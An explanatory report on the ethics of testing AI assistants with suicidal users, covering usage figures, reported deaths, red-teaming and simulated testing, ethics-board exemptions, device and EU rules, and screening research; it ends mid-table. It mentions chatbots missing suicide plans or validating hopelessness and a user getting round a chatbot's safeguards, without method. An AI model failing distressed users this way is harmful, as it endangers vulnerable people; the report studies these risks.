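# Ethical Ways to Evaluate AI Safety with People at Risk of Harm

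## Why AI assistants need testing with people in distress

An AI assistant is a conversational program that runs on a large language model. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose products. Companies market others, such as Woebot and Wysa, for mental health support. People talk to all of them about depression, anxiety and suicide, so developers and researchers test how assistants behave when a user is in danger. Most of these tests don't include anyone who is actually in danger. Researchers call someone an "at-risk participant" if their present state or history makes serious harm during a study more likely, for instance if they have suicidal thoughts or have attempted suicide. Whether such people should take part in tests of AI assistants, and on what terms, is a question of both research ethics and engineering.

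### How many people in distress use AI assistants

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so the first share amounts to about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated. By August 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million users, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at 1.35 million. OpenAI announced the same month that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). If that were a weekly count and the share had held, the number would be 1.5 million.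 These later totals reflect only growth in the user base, because the 0.15% estimate dates from October 2025.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms when it flags conversations so that it can catch more real cases. Because these cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong. As a hypothetical example, if 150 of every 100,000 users wrote about suicidal plans, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other users, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 incorrectly, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong. The figure could also be too low, because it covers only explicit indicators and may miss users who merely hint at wanting to be dead.

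Surveys measure the broader use of AI assistants for mental health. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports that 19.2% of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 42.8% of that group did so at least monthly. In an earlier survey of the same age group, from February and March 2025, the share was a little over one in eight, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*.

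Estimates for adults vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists figures from 24% to 47% for general adult samples. For people with a past or present mental health condition, it lists 49% in an American sample and 38% in a Dutch one. Differences in recruitment and question wording probably account for much of the spread. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

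The ethics of testing depend partly on whether the people at greatest risk are also the heaviest users. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least once a week, and 99 people (5.5%) were heavy users, a category that included anyone who used it daily for this purpose. After adjustment for other symptoms and social circumstances, the odds of heavy use were 2.42 times as high among respondents who had thought about killing themselves in the past year as among those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). The interval is wide because there were few heavy users. The panel does not represent the country, and a single survey cannot show whether distress leads to heavy use or heavy use deepens distress. Still, the association is strong enough to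 suggest that healthy volunteers are the wrong people to test with.

There is some evidence that people in distress are wary of chatbots. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would turn with suicidal thoughts, and chatbots ranked below professionals and below friends and family. The sample is small, and people's stated intentions may not match their behaviour. Even if only a minority confide in an assistant, that would still be a very large number of people.

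### Reported deaths and psychiatric crises

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry on Rottenberg's laptop. Her mother told NPR that Rottenberg's parents, best friend and human therapist had not known she was suicidal. Her parents chose not to sue, but other families have. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, ABC7 Bay Area reported. News outlets have also described people who became delusional or paranoid after long periods of chatbot use and ended up in psychiatric hospitals. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems at times did "not behave as intended in sensitive situations". In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed the company over user safety, according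 to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), the fullest survey of this coverage, examines 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a codable outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. These are counts of articles, so the same death can be counted more than once. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles; one relied on a police or medical record. Only four of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. Lawsuits featured in 42 of the 45 articles that the researchers could code for legal action, which suggests that the press mostly hears about cases once lawyers are involved.

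An authentic chat log is good evidence of what the assistant wrote, and one log is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen. But it doesn't show what the person would have done without the assistant. We also can't calculate a rate of harm from such logs, however many we collect, because nobody has counted the similar conversations that ended safely. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. Because a billion people use ChatGPT, some of those who die will have used it, whether it harmed them, helped them or made no difference. But a small rise in risk across a million vulnerable users would be just as hard to detect from news reports, so this uncertainty should give developers little comfort.

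### Red-teaming, simulated testing and field trials

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its failures. A tester may pose as a user in crisis, hide the purpose of a question, or wear down the assistant's safeguards over a long exchange. One success proves that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users encounter it, because the tester was looking for it. People in real distress can behave this way too. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described getting round a chatbot's safeguards while he was actively suicidal.

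In simulated testing, researchers send an assistant scripted or recorded messages, or have it talk with a language model instructed to play a person in distress. Clinicians or another model then score the replies. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, and it lets researchers compare two versions of an assistant on the same conversation. One such test by OpenAI uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they are likely to provoke a bad reply. Its error rate therefore doesn't measure how often the assistant fails in everyday use.

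Conversation length and disagreement over what counts as a good reply both complicate the scores. Saltz and Leibowicz report that assistants that cope well with a single explicit message often miss signs that build up gradually. A test made of single messages will miss this failure. In May 2026, OpenAI described detecting risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another on what made a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

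Even a perfect score would measure only a chatbot's text, not what happened to the person who read it. Many scoring schemes check whether a chatbot recommends 988, the US suicide and crisis line, which chatbots often fail to do, according to Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line.

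Field trials are the only one of these methods that can answer such questions. People use an assistant in their own lives for days or weeks while researchers measure the effects: whether users call a helpline, confide in a friend, stop seeing a therapist, or feel better or worse. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, for example, studies a mental health chatbot in real use, with a procedure for escalation, in which the software passes signs of danger to a human who contacts the participant. Field trials are slow and expensive, and unlike the other methods, they expose people to the assistant's mistakes. By the time researchers publish, the developer may have replaced the model. The trials are also too small to measure effects on suicide, which is rare even among people at high risk, so researchers must rely on less direct measures such as changes in suicidal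 thoughts.

### The dilemma of inclusion

Testing an AI assistant with people who have suicidal thoughts may harm some of them. The assistant may agree with a hopeless remark or overlook a suicide plan. Researchers may learn of a danger overnight and respond too late, or send police, which the participant may experience as a second harm. Trials commonly avoid these risks by excluding people at risk, but their results then describe only people who were unlikely to be harmed, while the product is sold to everyone.

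Those in favour of inclusion argue that people at risk already use assistants, alone and at night, with no researcher watching, so the alternative to a supervised trial is unsupervised use rather than safety. This argument is persuasive for people who already confide in a chatbot, but weaker for others. A researcher who gives an assistant to someone who would otherwise have called a friend exposes that person to a new risk, and the reluctance that Heo and colleagues found suggests that there are many such people. Researchers also take on duties that a bystander does not have, including a duty to act on what they learn.

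Even a five-minute questionnaire can raise the problem. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 328 respondents reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Respondents saw a warning about sensitive content, but the survey included no real-time risk assessment or crisis resources. It was also anonymous, which may well have made the answers more honest but meant that the researchers could not have contacted any of the 328.

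### Suicidal ideation and how researchers screen for it

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. Clinicians call it passive when a person wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, without thinking of killing themselves, and active when the person does think of killing themselves. Active ideation may include a method, an intention to act and a detailed plan. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate behaviour, though it and suicidal ideation often occur in the same people. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation.

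Trials of AI assistants mostly rely on three short instruments to find out where a participant stands.

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that people fill in themselves. Item 9 asks how often, over the last two weeks, they have had thoughts that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves in some way. The answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and researchers usually treat any score of 1 or more as positive. The item is quick but crude, because it doesn't distinguish between passive ideation, active ideation and thoughts of non-suicidal self-injury.

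The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) separates them. Its short screening version has six questions. Everyone answers questions 1, 2 and 6, and those who say yes to question 2 also answer questions 3 to 5. A "yes" to any question is a positive finding, but the next step depends on which question it was.

| Question | What it asks about | Usual risk level if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead, past month (passive) | Low |
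| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, past month (active) | Low |
| 3 | Thinking about a method | Moderate |
| 4 | Some intention to act | High |
| 5 | A plan, with intention to carry it out | High |
| 6 | An attempt, or preparation for one | High if within three months, otherwise moderate |

Researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health developed the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) for young patients in emergency departments. Four yes-or-no questions ask whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or felt that their family would be better off if they were dead, whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week, and whether they have ever attempted suicide. If the patient answers yes to any of these questions or refuses to answer, the screen is positive, and a fifth question asks whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves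 right now. Patients who answer yes to the fifth question need an immediate full safety evaluation, while those who answer no need a brief assessment to decide whether a full one is necessary.

The choice of instrument changes who counts as at risk. Someone who attempted suicide ten years ago and has had no suicidal thoughts since scores zero on item 9 of the PHQ-9, screens positive on the ASQ and is rated at moderate risk on the C-SSRS. None of the three can predict what an individual will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years.

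## What ethics review covers and what escapes it

An ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse permission. Most American boards work from the Common Rule, a set of regulations included in *Protection of Human Subjects* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2021). A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

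Researchers and ethics boards work through a series of questions about a study, and the answers to several of them can take it out of the review process. A test of an AI assistant with suicidal users may therefore get a full board debate, a quick look by a single reviewer, or no independent scrutiny. The level of scrutiny depends on more than the danger to participants.

### Is it research, and does it involve human subjects?

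The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes testing and evaluation, so a trial of an AI assistant can qualify even if the developer calls it product testing. But a company that compares two versions of its assistant only to decide which to release can argue that it is studying its own product, not seeking generalizable knowledge. This part of the definition depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of the risk.

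A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Tests with simulated users usually fall outside this definition. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play users at different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots, which six clinicians then rated. They concluded that this was not human subjects research because it involved no research participants or identifiable private information. The clinicians did the rating as part of their jobs. They read an average of 45 conversations each, many about suicide, with access to mental health support that the Common Rule did not require.

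A real user's conversation with an assistant about suicide is private information if the user can reasonably expect that nobody will publish it. A researcher who studies logs that identify the user is doing research on a human subject, even without contacting anyone. Studying logs falls outside the definition of human subjects research if the researcher can't readily work out who the user is. People in crisis write about their families, jobs and diagnoses, so deleting names may not be enough to hide who they are.

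### The exemption for "benign" interventions

Research on human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rule. For example, anonymous surveys of adults are exempt, as are surveys whose answers would not damage participants' finances, reputation, job prospects or legal position if leaked. Neither condition depends on whether the questions upset participants, so a survey about suicidal thoughts can be exempt if it protects their identities.

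The exemption that matters most for AI assistants covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive" and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and deciding how to share a small sum of money. Sabai's *IRB Exempt Categories* (2026), a commercial review company's chart for researchers, repeats this wording, so the test remained in use in January 2026.

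An intervention must be brief to qualify for this exemption. HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation from the department's advisory committee on research protections, puts the limit at a few hours on a single day. Researchers may collect data for longer, but if the intervention and the data collection are hard to separate, both together must be brief. The committee considered a hypothetical study in which nursing home staff play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. It found the music benign but the study too long to be exempt. The University of Oregon's *HRP 001a SOP Definitions Exempt* (2024) is looser and allows several sessions, but they must total no more than a few hours.

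In December 2025, WCG, a commercial ethics board, granted this exemption to a larger trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot that the researchers described as a "benign wellness tool". As part of that trial, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, followed two groups of American adults for 30 days each. On item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, 81 of 624 participants in the first group (13%) and 133 of 650 in the second (20.5%) screened positive.

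The trial was not "brief". It lasted a month, twice as long as the music study that the HHS committee ruled out. In the second group, software also searched the conversation transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking, which made the intervention hard to separate from the data collection. Under Oregon's reading, a person who opened the app for a few minutes at a time might have stayed within the limit, but the conversations were open-ended and continued for a month, so others might have exceeded it.

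Whether the intervention was "harmless" is more debatable. Having participants with suicidal thoughts doesn't show that a chatbot is dangerous, and some of them may have benefited. But the committee advised researchers to judge an intervention in light of the people who will receive it. Glasner and colleagues required the second group to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that enough participants would disclose suicidal thoughts to test the detection system. Researchers who plan for such disclosures have good reason to expect a bad reply could do harm. The exemption is hard to justify on this point too, though the case is less clear than on duration.

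Glasner and colleagues argue that the safety procedures were standard clinical care, neither introduced nor changed for research. The participants had real protections: they gave consent, and counsellors tried to reach those who reported suicidal thoughts. But an exemption means that no board has to conduct continuing review or decide whether such protections are adequate. The second group joined in July 2026, seven months after WCG's decision, under entry criteria that made suicidal thoughts more likely.

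### Minimal risk

If a study is not exempt, a reviewer asks whether it involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely, and no more severe, than what people face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If a study poses only minimal risk and is in a category on a published list, the board's chair or another experienced member can approve it alone, but only the full board can reject it.

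The general definition of minimal risk does not say whose daily life is the benchmark, though the separate rules for prisoners specify "healthy persons". Daily life is already dangerous for someone who thinks about suicide every day, so a board that used that person's life as the benchmark could classify serious risks as minimal. Using the daily life of healthy people avoids this problem.

Even then, boards can reasonably disagree about AI assistants. A board might conclude that talking to one in a study adds nothing to everyday risk because so many people already use them. But the definition of minimal risk covers the size of a harm as well as its probability, and an assistant that overlooks a suicide plan may contribute to a death. Some participants would also not have used an assistant without the trial. In most field trials with suicidal participants, the safer course is to treat the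 risk as more than minimal and send the study to the full board.

### Weighing risks and selecting participants

The board must then check that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It should count "only those risks and benefits that may result from the research". A participant's existing risk of suicide therefore doesn't count against a study, which makes it easier to include people at risk. But the board still has to estimate how much the assistant adds to that risk, and it may have little evidence to go on if the system is new.

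Boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the results as research risks. Suppose a trial with healthy volunteers falsely reassures a developer, who then releases an assistant that harms suicidal users. That harm falls outside the risks the board should count, but the board can still consider it indirectly by asking how much anyone would learn from a trial without suicidal participants.

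Selection of participants must also be "equitable". Boards should pay particular attention to people who are "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", and a study likely to include them needs additional safeguards. The rule's examples are "children, prisoners, individuals with impaired decision-making capacity, or economically or educationally disadvantaged persons".

The rule's list of vulnerable groups does not name suicidal adults. They don't clearly belong to any of the listed groups either, since many people with suicidal thoughts can understand a study and decide whether to join. An older version of the list included "mentally disabled persons", which the current version replaced with a narrower phrase about decision-making capacity. The list only gives examples, so a board can still treat suicidal adults as vulnerable. But the rule defines vulnerability by how easily someone can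 be pressured into taking part. A suicidal adult may be able to resist that pressure and still be more likely than others to come to serious harm after agreeing to take part.

The rules for children and prisoners show what a category of one's own brings. They bind research that HHS conducts or supports.

| Group | Does the "benign" exemption apply? | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | No | A parent's permission and, where appropriate, the child's own agreement. Above minimal risk, the study must offer the child a prospect of direct benefit, or else add only slightly to minimal risk and promise vitally important knowledge about the child's condition |
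| Prisoners | Only if a broader study happens to include a few | A prisoner or prisoners' representative on the board, a limited set of permitted topics, risks that free volunteers would accept, and no effect on parole |
| Suicidal adults | Yes, if the study meets its terms | None specific to them |

If a study with children meets none of these conditions, the Secretary of HHS can still allow it after consulting experts and the public. A psychiatric patient detained in a hospital after a suicide attempt counts as a prisoner only if the detention replaces criminal prosecution or imprisonment. A board that reviews prison research must have a member who can speak for prisoners, but a board that reviews suicide research doesn't need a member who has been suicidal or has treated someone who was. It may invite such experts, but they can't vote.

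### Exclusion as a harm

International guidelines put more weight on what people lose when researchers leave them out. The World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known ethical code for medical research, in October 2024. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* gives one reason for the change. Jack Resneck, a former president of the association, wrote that "a default of exclusion" for vulnerable people had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge".

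Under the revised declaration, vulnerability can come from changing circumstances as well as fixed characteristics, which suits suicidal ideation because it fluctuates. Researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion, and must give vulnerable participants suitable support. But the research must respond to these participants' needs, and researchers should include them only if a less vulnerable group could not take part instead, or if leaving them out would deepen existing disparities. For example, healthy volunteers can test whether an app's menus are easy to use, but they can't replace suicidal participants in a study of how suicidal people respond to an assistant's advice over several weeks.

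The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), take a similar approach. Guideline 15 encourages boards to identify the particular features that put a person at risk rather than label whole classes of people as vulnerable. Specific protections should then match those features, which for a suicidal participant might include a recent attempt, or living alone with nobody to call. The provisions on fair selection also recognise that researchers may need to make special efforts to include groups whose absence from research worsens their health.

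Neither document binds American boards unless an institution or funder adopts it. The Common Rule's requirement of equitable selection permits the same reasoning, but a board is unlikely to have to defend turning suicidal people away, and it may have to explain a death if it admits them.

### How boards treat online suicide research

In *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of such caution. They identified 18 finished or ongoing studies of online programs for people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and in 2018 invited 30 of the investigators to complete a survey. Of the 15 who did, seven had had trouble getting ethics approval, and six described conflicts between boards' views and their own. One respondent complained that boards don't understand that people "are accessing suicide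 related websites anyway".

None of the 15 investigators had seen an adverse event that they attributed to their program. This is only mildly reassuring, because the group was small, had an interest in the answer, and judged for itself what had caused each event. The survey did not include board members, who might have described the same disputes quite differently.

Eleven of the 15 respondents thought that safety measures had affected the validity of their research. Most safety plans need a phone number, and often a doctor's name, so people who want to stay anonymous drop out, although they may be the most likely to use an online program. A call from a worried researcher can also help the person who receives it, so if people in the comparison group get such calls too, the program looks less effective than it is. Three respondents worried that participants would understate their suicidal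 thoughts to avoid triggering the safety procedure.

Still, these projects went ahead, and only three of the 18 studies excluded people because their suicide risk was too severe. Two respondents had discussed their plans openly with their boards, and one respondent said that because of these early talks, "we did not have major problems down the track". Boards can evidently approve research with people at high risk. But they were mostly reviewing self-help courses, safety-planning apps and similar programs, and a reviewer could read much of that content in advance.

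### Two hard cases

Ethics reviewers cannot read an AI assistant's conversations before they happen. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Iran in which language models conducted psychiatric interviews with adult volunteers, choosing their own questions as the conversation went on. A second model then suggested possible diagnoses for experts to review, but the participants did not see these suggestions. An ethics committee at the University of Tehran approved the study only after an extended review, because the researchers could not fully specify beforehand how the interviews would go or how sensitive they would be.

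The researchers offered the committee a set of limits instead of a script. They first ran the system on simulated patients, some with suicidal thoughts, to see how it handled a crisis. Volunteers could skip any question or press a button to end the interview. If the model recognised acute danger, it was to stop the interview, display a fixed message directing the person to human help, and flag the session for review. This is a sensible way to review an unpredictable system, because the committee can examine what the system does when something goes wrong even though it can't approve each sentence.

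The results also show how far such limits can be trusted. Of 143 people who registered, 113 finished an interview or stopped early for safety reasons, and the researchers analysed 101 interviews. Psychologists flagged poor crisis handling in two of them. Of the 80 participants who answered questions about both comfort and distress, 15 agreed that the interview had increased their distress, and 11 of those 15 also said they had felt comfortable. No one measured distress beforehand or followed it up, so the increase may have lasted minutes or days. Four interviews were too short for the main analysis, so the safety figures leave out some of the sessions that a participant or the model stopped early for safety reasons.

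The study collected no names or contact details. This protected participants' privacy but left the researchers with no direct way to call someone in danger, and their records don't show whether anyone completed the follow-up on flagged sessions. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards could not guarantee the system would detect a crisis. Oddly, a single interview of at most 16 exchanges went through extended review in Tehran, while a month of conversation with Sona was exempt in the United States. The two countries have different rules, but Tehran's scrutiny suited the risk better.

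The other case concerns who should do the reviewing. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 60 women in Afghanistan in January 2024. Twenty chatted for an hour with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and twenty with a version the researchers had instructed to be a supportive listener. The other twenty were on a waiting list. The researchers judged local ethics review "not feasible" because other countries did not recognise the Taliban government and because it had restricted women. A committee at Kyoto University in Japan approved the trial.

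Two Afghan members of the research team checked the chatbot's language and tone, but they were not independent of the study. A committee in Kyoto would struggle to judge whether a relative or an official might discover a woman's conversation, or where she could go for help. Afghanistan had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people in 2016. Afghan clinicians and women's advocates living abroad could have provided some of this knowledge without involving the government.

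On a 42-point scale of anxiety and depression, average scores over the following week fell by 2.6 points in the supportive-listener group but rose by 3.15 points in the plain GPT-4 group. That rise was statistically significant, and Sahab and colleagues suggest that the plain version's lack of empathy may explain it. But the waiting list's scores also rose, by 1.65 points, and the two groups finished almost level, at 20.5 and 20.2. The trial therefore doesn't establish that plain GPT-4 made the women worse, but a reviewer would have wanted a plan for that possibility.

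The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki calls for approval in both the sponsoring and the host country when research crosses borders. Applied strictly, this rule would have blocked the Afghan trial and excluded women who have very little other mental health care. The declaration also warns against the harms of exclusion. Where a government makes independent local review impossible, a substitute panel with local knowledge seems better than a ban or a distant committee working alone.

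### Company tests on live users

The Common Rule covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency. A company that pays for its own tests, on a product that no agency regulates as a medical device, is generally outside it. Such a company can change how its assistant answers suicidal users, give the new version to half of them and compare the results without asking any ethics board. It would make no difference if the test were plainly research and plainly risky. (Whether users have agreed to such experiments is a separate question.)

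Some company studies do go to a review board. Many universities review all their research on people, whoever funds it, and medical journals expect authors to report an ethics decision. A few states go further than federal law. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to privately funded research. Companies can also hire a commercial board such as WCG. The federal rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but the company still chooses and pays the board. The tests least likely to get outside review are therefore those a company runs on its own users and never intends to publish.

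### When medical-device rules apply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of medical devices, which apply regardless of who funds the trial. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle with no connection to a disease. An app that promises to treat depression would normally be a device, while one that offers help with everyday stress may not be, even if both run on the same language model and attract the same users.

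If the product is a device, its trial generally needs a board's approval and the participants' informed consent. The FDA's rules have no exemption like the one for benign behavioral interventions. The sponsor and the board must also consider whether the device poses a significant risk, meaning a potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare. If it does, the trial also needs the FDA's permission. If not, the board's approval is enough, though some simpler duties still apply, such as monitoring the trial and keeping records.

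Calling a product "wellness" can both support an exemption from the Common Rule and keep the product outside FDA oversight. General-purpose assistants avoid FDA oversight even more easily, because their makers usually offer them for writing, coding and conversation rather than for treatment. The FDA can look beyond a product's label for evidence of what its maker intends, but an assistant does not become a medical device just because many people confide suicidal thoughts to it.

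### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so developers can't avoid the law by calling an early release an experiment. Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world testing of high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and the triage of emergency patients.

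A developer that wants to test one of these systems on the public must get the national market surveillance authority to approve its plan. In many cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test, it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the developer must report serious incidents. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection. Suicidal adults are again not named, although a serious mental illness may count as a disability.

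Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, which covers real-world testing of high-risk systems, does not replace ethics review where European or national law requires it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is likely to be a medical device, in which case a clinical investigation of it falls under the EU's medical device regulation and requires review by an ethics committee. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems and to extend Article 60 to some regulated products, including medical devices. Sponsors therefore have to check which version of the article applies when a trial begins.

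The Act does not classify a general-purpose assistant as high-risk merely because people talk to it about suicide. It requires the developer to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and it forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to consult an ethics committee before trying a new way of answering suicidal users.

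## How taking part in research affects suicidal people

Clinicians and ethics boards have long feared that asking people about suicide could give them the idea or strengthen suicidal thoughts they already have. This would be an iatrogenic effect, a harm caused by the research itself. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% of whom would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for fear of encouraging suicidal thoughts. About a third of 103 general practitioners in England believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

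Dazzi and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which ethics committees want evidence that a study will not cause distress or suicidal thoughts, but researchers can gather it only if committees let them run studies. The same problem affects trials of AI assistants, because a trial that admits people at risk has to ask them about suicide, if only to find out who is in danger. Such a trial could not be safe if the questions themselves did serious harm.

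### Testing whether the questions do harm

The most direct test compares people who answer questions about suicide with similar people who don't. *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) compared 1,172 high-school students who answered such questions with 1,170 who did not, two days later. Other events during those two days, such as exams or a weekend, happened to both groups. Among students with depression, 18.9% of those who had seen the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, against 23.8% of those who had not, according to PsychiatryOnline. Depressed students were only part of the sample, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if asking about suicide caused suicidal thoughts.

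Many studies instead measure the same people before and after they take part. This is easier to arrange, but it makes a fall in suicidal thoughts hard to interpret. Suicidal thoughts come and go, and people tend to seek treatment or join a study when they feel especially bad, so many would feel better a few weeks later whatever the researchers did. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, in which a group with extreme scores on one occasion usually has less extreme scores on the next.

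A trial of an online self-help course shows how large the effect of taking part can be. In *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts*, average scores for suicidal thoughts fell from 15.2 to 10.7 among people who took the course. Scores in the control group also fell, from 14.5 to 12.2, about half as much. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the course with the whole fall of 4.5 points. The researchers also phoned 31 people in the control group because their scores had passed a safety threshold, so even the control group's smaller fall may include some effect of taking part.

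### What the reviews found

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers from 2001 to 2013, covering adults and adolescents in the general population and in at-risk groups. None reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. However, this is only a count of papers, and a small study can easily miss a real harm. Several of the papers also tested interventions that went beyond asking questions. One evaluated a suicide-prevention program in schools, and another evaluated a telephone counselling service. In a third, people who received a phone call a month after a suicide attempt were less likely to make another attempt over 13 months than people who received none. That result is a good reason to phone people after an attempt, but it is little evidence about the effect of a questionnaire.

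DeCou and Schumann's (2017) meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 studies that had followed participants over time and explicitly looked for harm. Pooling studies can reveal effects that are too small to detect in any one study. DeCou and Schumann found no significant harmful effect and concluded that universal screening for suicidality is appropriate.

Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies but pooled only the eight that compared people who had been asked the questions with people who had not. The questions had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, non-suicidal self-injury or distress, either immediately or later. The best evidence came from randomised trials, but some of these gave too little detail for the reviewers to judge their risk of bias. They therefore want more trials with a low risk of bias before anyone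 draws a firm conclusion.

The most favourable figures come from *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 18 studies and reported that suicidal thoughts fell by g = −0.13. Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. On a scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, this is a fall of about one point. A randomly chosen score from after the study would be lower than one from before it roughly 54% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The fall is statistically significant, but few participants would notice it.

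Blades and colleagues also reported an odds ratio of 0.714 for suicidal behaviour. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 in 100 people who were never exposed to the questions later attempt suicide, their odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 0.714 gives odds of 0.038, or about 3.6 in 100 people who were exposed. If the questions caused this difference, the benefit is substantial.

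The type of comparison matters a great deal. National Elf Service's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm in fact it may help*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, separates the results by study design.

| Outcome | Same people, before and after | Exposed people against unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
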